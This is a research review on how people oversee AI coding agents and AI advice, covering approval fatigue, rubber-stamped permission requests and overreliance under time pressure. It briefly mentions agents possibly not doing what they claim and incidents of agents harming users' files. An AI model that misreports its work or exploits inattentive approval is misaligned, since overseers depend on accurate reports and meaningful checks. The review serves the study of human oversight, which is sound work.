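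Reading all of an agent's code does not guarantee that a reviewer understands it either. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit", but also that they were no judge of Go. Their review was exemplary by the usual measures, but someone new to a language can tell only whether the code resembles good code.

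Other developers did try to understand the code. One approved every line when working on software that was part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that depended on someone knowing how the code worked. The same developers could be far more relaxed about prototypes and demonstrations. So they did not always focus on completion, and having to explain the code to others seems to have been one reason they read it closely.

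Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the company's habits may have shaped the findings. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents small jobs that took about a minute at most. Agents now often work for hours, so a developer who still looks only at the plan and the result misses far more of the work than before.

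### Requests for approval

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In principle, this forces the supervisor to think before the agent acts. Dhanorkar and colleagues report more about plans and tests than about these requests, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on them. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

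Of those 107, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve them by default. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at riskier requests (those to write, to delete or to gain extra system privileges). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a fast tool.

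These are self-reports, and they are not entirely consistent. When asked about their attention in general, 70.1% of survey respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. Some may count a glance at the file name as close attention. Similarly, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% doubted that agents always did what they claimed, so at least a third must have given both answers. In interviews, where researchers could ask follow-up questions, almost half of the practitioners described their understanding as partial or absent. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me."

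Approval fatigue is a decline in supervisors' attention to approval requests after they have handled many of them. It could develop because nearly all requests are harmless and they tend to look alike. Reading one carefully takes time and usually changes nothing, while approving it lets the work resume at once. After a few hundred requests, a supervisor may approve them out of habit, including the rare dangerous one.

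Most of the evidence for this is self-reported, including everything Salerno and colleagues report. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on self-reports when they argue that overseers struggle to stay engaged. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses a somewhat different source, 290 incident reports about agents and people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some by switching on a "YOLO mode" that turns off all prompts. The paper attributes this to fatigue from answering hundreds of requests. That is plausible, but a collection of incidents cannot show how attention changed from one request to the next, and some of these users may have wanted to get on with other things from the start.

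In 31 of these incident reports, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a supervisor who isn't tired and reads every word of the request can't tell from it what that code does.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

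That drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though the people who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful to begin with. The starting figure matters more, because if about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command when they were still fresh, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who were not working on their own projects had little to lose, so they may have focused from the start on getting through the session. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

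Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This figure alone is little evidence of how much attention users pay, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem willing to engage when they have something to judge that they understand and care about, but plans may also be wrong more often than commands are dangerous.

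People also approve actions they never asked for even when there are too few requests to tire them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second relied on an automatic reviewer. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

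Those who wrote their own rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which postponed most of the decisions. They often approved the requests that followed, including those for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that the agent carried out in this group. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who reviewed everything. If the number of requests were the main reason for careless approval, this group should have blocked more. The groups differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not show that fewer requests make people less careful. Some participants may also have read a request properly and liked the idea, even though they had not asked for it.

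Together, the two experiments suggest that reducing the number of requests would solve only part of the problem. Even early on, people approve requests they should question, and receiving more requests may make this worse.

### Reviews before and after agents arrive

If working with agents makes people less attentive, they should review code differently after adopting them. Awan (2026) examined the records of 669 developers across 103 code repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers adopted agents.

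Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories without any agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way, so the change among developers who adopted agents is not strong evidence of complacency. The analysis uses a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that adopted agents. If review time fell by 30% in both groups, a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall to agents, while this method would estimate their effect as zero. Awan concludes that the decline in reviewing reflects wider changes in software development.

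The result is also a reason to treat self-reports with some caution. Developers who say in a survey that they have become less careful since they started using agents are comparing before and after from memory, and they cannot know how they would have changed without agents.

However, developers in the comparison group may have used some AI, since a repository can show no agent activity while its developers use chatbots or coding assistants on their own machines. If AI had made reviewers less careful in both groups, the subtraction would hide that effect. The records also track how people review but don't measure what they understand, and someone who approves a change quickly may know the code well.

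Developers who adopted agents seemed to become more conscientious in some respects. Awan finds that their descriptions of proposed changes grew 76.8% longer and all three measures of testing improved somewhat, while their coding effort stayed about the same. This fits the experiment with planted faults, where most people put in extra work and the question was whether they had spent it on the right thing. Longer descriptions and more tests could mean that developers were thinking more about their code, but a developer can also ask an agent to write both.

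## Is it a bias or a sensible economy of effort?

A person who accepts an agent's work without checking it may be making a mistake, or may have judged correctly that checking would take more effort than it would save. Researchers disagree about which is true of most people.

According to one account, people avoid mental effort where they can, and a fluent, confident answer suppresses the doubt that would otherwise make them stop and think. On this view, skipping checks is a bias, because people do it even when a check would be worth the effort, and feel sure of themselves while doing it. According to the other account, people weigh the effort of a check against its likely benefit, though not necessarily consciously, and skip it when it isn't worth the trouble.

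Both accounts predict that people will often skip checks, so finding unchecked work doesn't show which account is right. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences. If fluency suppresses their doubt, worse consequences should have less effect, because they don't think they are making a mistake.

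### When skipping a check pays

In an invented example, an agent gets 5% of its jobs wrong. A check takes the supervisor three minutes and catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error takes 40 minutes to deal with later. Over 100 jobs, the supervisor would spend 300 minutes checking and catch three of the five expected errors, which would save 120 minutes. Skipping the checks would therefore save 180 minutes overall.

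In general, checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the share of jobs the agent gets wrong, *d* is the share of errors a check catches, *L* is the cost of a missed error and *c* is the cost of a check. With the figures above, a missed error would have to cost more than 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6) = 100 minutes before checking paid.

The answer can be different for the supervisor and for everyone else. If a missed error wastes 40 minutes of the supervisor's time and 160 of a customer's, a three-minute check saves six minutes on average. Only 1.2 of those six minutes are the supervisor's, which is less than the check takes, so the supervisor still has no selfish reason to do it.

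The supervisor may also have the wrong error rate in mind. When a missed error wastes 40 minutes, checking saves time overall if the agent gets more than 12.5% of its jobs wrong. Perhaps it really gets 20% wrong, but three-quarters of its errors are discovered so late that nobody traces them back to it. The supervisor sees problems in 5% of jobs, takes that for the error rate and stops checking, although each check would have saved 4.8 minutes on average, more than it took. Someone who never checks also loses the best way to find out that the estimate is wrong.

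Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how many errors it catches. A reviewer who only reruns the agent's own tests may catch very few. If a check catches only 10% of errors, a missed error has to waste 600 minutes before the same three-minute check saves time on average. Reviewers who don't know what to look for therefore have less reason to check.

All these figures are averages, and a supervisor who can tell which jobs are risky can do better by checking only those. Most practitioners in a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they look harder at riskier permission requests, and developers in interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues said they were more relaxed about prototypes. Sonar's finding that only 48% of developers always verify AI code is not by itself evidence of bias, because always verifying may waste time.

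### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the weighing account directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 online participants solved mazes that each had four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies.

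In some conditions, the AI also showed its route. When its suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Participants learned during practice whether their answers were right, but not during the test.

The first study, with 340 people, varied task difficulty by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no measurable difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest. Vasconcelos and colleagues reason that tracing a highlighted route saves hardly any work in a maze that is easy to solve anyway, but a lot in the largest.

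The second study varied the difficulty of the explanation. Another 170 people got the route as a written list of steps ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to map onto the maze. On both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route. They did no better or worse than people who got no explanation, which counts somewhat against the idea that merely having an explanation makes people trust an AI more.

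In the third study, the researchers made the AI's mistakes as obvious as they could. For 16 new participants, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. This reduced overreliance compared with no explanation or a written one, but was not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted route. For 15 others, the route turned blue after the wall, and nobody in this small group accepted a wrong suggestion.

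In the fourth study, 114 participants solved large mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. The highlighted route also reduced overreliance, as it had in the first study.

The last study, with 76 people, measured how much people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find where participants had no preference. Participants valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

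Some of these results have other possible explanations. A line that turns blue after crossing a wall is hard to miss, so people may have rejected those suggestions without deciding to check them. On large mazes, some people may have tried to check, got lost and then relied on the AI. The effect of pay is the clearest evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because a higher bonus does not make the AI's mistakes any easier to see.

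The weighing account is also rather hard to disprove. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted routes would reduce overreliance on medium mazes too. When this didn't happen, they suggested that those mazes might not have been hard enough. They explain the results of Bansal and colleagues similarly, proposing that the reviews were too easy to need an explanation and that the arguments about the law questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but without a separate measure of effort, the account can explain almost any null result this way. The study that priced explanations partly provides such a measure.

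The maze explanations had an unusual advantage because people could fully check the answer by following the route. A coding agent's summary of its changes does not allow this, since a supervisor could read everything it says about the billing function and still have to think of refunds on their own. The maze studies therefore suggest that explanations reduce overreliance when they make errors easy to spot, which most explanations of an agent's work may not do.

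### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, put more weight on fluency. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. In their view, surrender involves more than saving effort, because people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative, which weakens the inner signal that an answer needs a second look.

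Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short rationale each time.

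In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, the rate for wrong advice was 73.2%, again counting only cases in which people had chosen to consult the chatbot. Press accounts such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* nevertheless give the 79.8% figure as a general rate of 80%.

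Even that figure probably overstates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on ten cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having followed it, so the drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

Participants also lost nothing on average by having the chatbot. If it was right half the time, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it, and probably with less thought. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But it takes only a few seconds to add ten cents to $1.10 and see that the chatbot is wrong. People who skip such a quick check either have almost nothing to gain from a right answer or don't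 think to doubt the one they have.

After a second experiment on time pressure, Shaw and Nave ran a third experiment with 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
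| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected by people who consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, and people also followed right advice slightly more often. They had become more selective, as the weighing account predicts. But they still followed wrong advice well over half the time when they consulted the chatbot.

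The harm from wrong advice didn't shrink either. People did about 12 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone, and about 19 points worse if they had the bonus and feedback. The difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. But most of the improvement seems to have come from people thinking harder about the puzzles, with or without AI.

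The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Feedback shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes, so it changes their estimate of the error rate as well as their motivation.

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People with a higher need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, solved more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong. Either account can explain this, since thinking is less of a burden to someone who enjoys it. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a related effect in their largest mazes and didn't find one.

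### When the AI is usually wrong

Participants in the puzzle experiments had the task of giving answers, but a careful supervisor often needs to admit not knowing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people choose that response. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

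When they weren't paid for accuracy, people working alone declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People with AI advice declined between 1% and 6%, but they got only 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI advice.

Three of the experiments also tested payment. Participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment raised the accuracy of people with AI in all three experiments, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. The average rose from about 9% to 16%, still far below the 27% that people managed without AI or payment. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the advice, those who stood to gain or lose money asked for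 it somewhat less often.

Effort alone can't explain these results, because saying "I don't know" takes less work than asking the AI, reading its reply and typing it in. In the third payment experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people still almost never declined to answer. A fluent answer may have removed their doubts. Or they may have wanted to fill in the box, because giving an answer feels more like finishing the question than saying "I don't know" does. That would be a very pure case of task-completion focus, but we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

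Using the AI was also expensive. In the first paid experiment, participants with AI got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, so they got about 81% wrong. They therefore lost more than six cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about one cent. Anyone who declined every question lost nothing.

From the participants' point of view, though, answering made sense, because they badly overestimated their chance of being right. Those with both AI and payment reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If they had really had a 73.5% chance of being right, they could have expected to gain almost five cents per question by answering.

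The experiments show how strongly people act on the expectation that an AI is right, without showing that the expectation was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI can't have been sensible, because it was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They never saw the model's name, and anyone used to getting correct facts from chatbots might expect one to know the colour of a football shirt. Several newer models that the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

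Saving effort is a weaker excuse for accepting a wrong answer when people could have remembered the right one. Some people must have done this, since those with AI got fewer questions right than those without it. They could have caught those mistakes from memory, without doing any research.

### How much checking is enough?

Under the payment rule in the film experiments, people should answer only when they are more likely to be right than wrong. Supervisors seldom have such a clear standard. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, raised this as an objection to research on automation complacency. They argued that researchers should call operators complacent only after working out how often an ideal operator would look at the automated system and showing that the real operators look less often. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency,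 because even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere. Few studies had established how often that operator should look.

One way to answer this question is to calculate how people should divide their attention and compare that with what they do. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) did this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, for a flight simulation in which people handled several tasks, one of them automated. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and finds the best one. When they applied it to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, but became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been making these people complacent, they should have become less efficient, so the researchers concluded that complacency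 did not fit the data.

This answers part of the objection by showing that researchers can calculate an ideal, but the ideal depends on the model. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best pattern of monitoring is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the formula above, a lower error rate makes checking less worthwhile. Two researchers using different models could therefore watch the same operator and disagree about whether the operator was complacent.

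Another possible reply is that the standard needn't be ideal, and that a plant's own rule about how often to check is enough. This makes complacency easy to measure, but when an operator checks less often than the rule requires, the operator may be biased or the rule may be wasteful.

The objection applies equally to research on AI agents. A low rate of checking shows bias only if more checking would have been worth the time, and studies of agents seldom work out whether it would. It may not have been worth the time for the supervisors themselves. Anthropic's paid testers had little to lose by approving a dangerous command, so *L* in the formula was close to zero for them, and even a check of a few seconds would not have been worth their time.

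### Which account fits which findings?

The idea that people weigh effort against benefits is the better explanation where their behaviour changes with how hard it is to check or how much a mistake matters, as it did in the mazes and when Shaw and Nave's participants were offered money and given feedback. It also fits the experiment in which Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned from explanations only when they had no recommendation to follow, since reading the explanation was then the easiest way to get an answer. It fits the loan officers who declined to see the AI's reasons only if avoiding uncomfortable knowledge counts as a benefit.

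Weighing whether checking is worth the effort does not explain why people become so confident. Shaw and Nave's participants were surer of themselves with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and in the film experiment confidence rose much more with an AI that was almost always wrong. Fluency is a plausible cause, but these experiments didn't compare fluent advice with clumsy advice, and people's past experience of AI could have the same effect. The weighing account is also hard to reconcile with the AI user who described unthinking acceptance to Dissanayake and colleagues as a "discipline problem", because someone who had decided that checking wasn't worth it would have no reason to call it that.

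In the experiment with planted faults, the most common failure was making extra checks that weren't aimed at any particular risk. Neither account explains this, because those participants had not avoided the work of checking or saved any time.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two accounts. People do seem to weigh whether a check is worth making, but they rely on their own estimate of how often the AI is wrong, and fluent answers and unnoticed defects lower that estimate. A supervisor may be right to skip checks on an agent that gets 5% of its jobs wrong. If a new kind of job raises the rate to 20% and the results look as polished as before, the same supervisor will probably keep skipping checks.

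## What does time pressure change?

A deadline can make a supervisor skip checks even when the supervisor knows the agent is no more reliable than before. Three minutes spent checking one job are no longer available for another that is due at noon. An experiment without AI suggests that people respond to this tradeoff. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, 99 people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. Under time pressure, uncertainty influenced them less and they repeated their past choices more often, which the paper links to the mental effort of reasoning. A supervisor who has approved an agent's last ten jobs might likewise approve the eleventh.

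Time pressure may also affect people who intend to check. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that stress narrows attention, so people are less vigilant and use less of the information in front of them. A stressed reviewer may read the lines about approved charges in the billing function and never think about the refunds.

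Another possible mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from a number or answer they have seen and adjust it too little. Suppose an AI estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. A pathologist notices some healthy cells the AI seems to have counted, lowers the estimate to 35%, finds that plausible and stops. With another minute, they might have lowered it to 25%. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) cites evidence that time pressure makes people stop adjusting sooner, and a theory that stopping early is a sensible trade of accuracy for time. Anchoring is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument about bias and economy.

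### The alien-medicine experiments

Swaroop and colleagues had online participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For one alien, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. The best medicine scored full marks, a medicine that worked but covered fewer symptoms scored half, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always copying it would have scored 70 out of 100. It gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason.

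One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's advice before answering, and a third answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The last group got a random mix of these arrangements. Two countdown clocks on the screen created time pressure. One covered the whole shift, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time ran out, though people could take longer.

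In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. In the second, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, either with or without the clocks. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted. The table gives each result without the clocks, then with them.

| | Score out of 100 | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
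| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First experiment** | | | |
| No AI | 58 → 59 | 63 → 41 | |
| Advice before answering | 74 → 72 | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| Advice after answering | 75 → 75 | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| Mix | 70 → 65 | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| No AI | 66 → 51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice before answering | 77 → 74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after answering | 79 → 76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
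| Mix | 73 → 73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Time pressure had its clearest effect on overreliance in the second experiment, where overreliance rose from 41% to 59% among people who saw the AI's advice before answering. Their score hardly changed, while people without AI lost 15 points. If we looked only at scores, the AI would seem to have protected its users from the effects of time pressure.

But they also worked much faster with the clocks. At these average speeds, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in a shift without the clocks and 29 with them. They would accept about seven faulty recommendations per shift instead of two or three, but they would also prescribe far more of the right medicines. Whether the clocks made things worse therefore depends on how much harm a bad prescription does compared with leaving a patient untreated.

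The first experiment showed smaller differences, apparently because people who had worked with the clocks kept their new habits when the clocks disappeared. Those who started without clocks were slow in their first shift, sped up when the clocks came on, and stayed fast in the next shift without them. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and continue that way even if it makes them less accurate. If so, a team that stops reading its agents' work during a busy month may not start again afterwards.

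Practice could also explain this, since people usually get faster at puzzles, and everyone in the first experiment had seen the clocks by the end of the second shift. One result suggests that the clocks played a part. How much people overrelied in a first shift without clocks did not predict how much they overrelied later, whereas people in the second experiment who never saw a clock were consistent from one half to the other. But a five-minute shift had time for only about five aliens, and so about two faulty recommendations, which are very few to base a prediction on.

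Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied on the AI. Even under time pressure, the group that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI and people working alone. The group that overrelied more also scored higher than people working alone, but not significantly higher than the AI. Some of this is true by definition, because people beat the AI by rejecting its faulty advice. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and scored them on the second half.

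None of the personality traits in the study significantly predicted who would overrely, not even need for cognition, though the researchers measured each trait with only a few questions. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who overrelied more scored 55 when they saw the advice first and 70 when they answered first. People who overrelied less scored about the same either way. This comparison was exploratory and used only the group with mixed arrangements, so the sample is small.

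### Puzzles against a countdown

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second chatbot experiment. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no time limit. Everyone could consult the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as a baseline.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles solved with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
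| Puzzles on which people opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The countdown clearly lowered accuracy, but Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some of the drop may come from people who would have answered correctly with more time. People opened the chatbot slightly less often under the countdown. When they did consult it, they rejected about a quarter of its wrong answers, with or without the time limit.

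But people under time pressure who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. In an analysis that pooled all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a countdown rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without it. They rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong in 13.8% of cases, about 8 points more. Shaw and Nave conclude that time pressure increases cognitive surrender, but they base this on a comparison of surrender with successful rejection. Most of the change seems to be that hurried people could no longer work out the answer for themselves.

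This differs from the result of Swaroop and colleagues' alien study, perhaps because participants got the advice differently. Swaroop and colleagues put the recommendation on the screen, so accepting it was the quickest way to finish. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, ask and read the reply, which used up part of their 30 seconds. Supervising agents is more like the alien study, because the finished work arrives whether or not the supervisor has time to think about it.

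### Pathologists and passport photos

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI system that was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

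The researchers measured how far each person's estimate moved from their original figure towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. At those averages, someone who first said 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would answer 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. The effect is statistically significant but small, and part of the movement may come from people giving slightly different estimates on different days.

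Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 cases without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without time pressure and 27.8 with it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to be confident about the difference. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

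The countdown worsened the participants' unaided estimates by an average of less than two points. With the AI, their estimates worsened by half a point, which could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a time limit on each one, so their experiment may not show how pathologists behave on a busy day.

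Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied face matching, which border officers do under time pressure. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

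People's first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. Their final answers were right 78% and 80% of the time, so the system made up for most of the accuracy lost to the shorter viewing time. They also switched between "same" and "different" more often after two seconds, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%. Their first answers were worse, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to switch. As Hua and colleagues point out, the extra switching therefore doesn't have to mean that people had become more deferential.

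Seeing the system's wrong verdicts made people less accurate at every viewing time, but the drop was not significantly larger when they had less time. The system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces had found no significant effects.

### Whose answer comes first

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people have before giving their own answer from the time they then have to consider the AI's suggestion. Participants did spatial reasoning and estimated how many items they saw. The effect of having less time before the first answer depended on the task, but people followed the AI's suggestion less when they had less time to consider it.

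Anchoring can reconcile this with the alien experiments. People in a hurry tend to keep whatever answer they already have. If the advice comes first, they keep the AI's answer and overrely on it. If they have already answered for themselves, they keep their own answer, and Cao and colleagues did find that people generally stuck to their first responses. Anchoring also fits the results with faces, because Hua and colleagues limited only the time for looking, which left people with a weak first answer and as long as they liked to replace it. It fits less well with Swaroop and colleagues' results, where participants who answered first overrelied slightly more under time pressure, but that pressure applied both before and after they saw the advice.

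Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time makes people anchor less on an AI's answer when they see it first. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed its correct predictions for eight students whom participants had a fair chance of judging correctly. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. They rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time did not simply make them disagree more overall.

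The study is small, and each person saw only two reversed predictions at each speed. Participants also couldn't save time by deciding early, but a supervisor who gets 25 seconds instead of 10 can still approve the work after five and move on.

### Does hurry stop people reading the reasons?

Time pressure could lower accuracy or make people engage less with the AI's reasons, and researchers often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second. Hurried people made more mistakes in Shaw and Nave's baseline puzzle, the face task and the unaided tumour estimates, but they had no AI advice to engage with. People who think as hard as they can for ten seconds will still do worse than people who think for a minute.

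The best evidence that people check less under time pressure comes from a simulated medical search task. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters, sometimes with automated help. Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had the help. Unlike accuracy, the amount of searching measures what people did before they decided, but it doesn't show whether they thought about why the system had given its answer.

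Swaroop and colleagues come closest to testing that, because their AI gave a reason that people could check against the rules. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first accepted more faulty recommendations, which suggests that fewer of them checked. But half of the faulty recommendations were for second-best medicines, which did treat the alien. Someone could check the reason, find it sound and accept the medicine without looking for a better one. A later test of what people remembered from the explanations, like the one Gajos and Mamykina used, might distinguish people who did this from people who never checked.

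*Offloading Score* (2026) introduces a measure of how much people rely on AI when they program. To validate it, the researchers gave 20 people one hour to build a web application and another 20 people four hours. They expected higher scores in the one-hour group because of "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. Three of the studies they cite are the alien puzzles, the faces and an earlier paper on AI in pathology. Building a web application in an hour is much closer to supervising an agent than judging an image in ten seconds is. But the experiment tests the measure by assuming that time pressure increases reliance, so a higher score in the one-hour group would be weak evidence that it does.

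### When following the AI is the right choice

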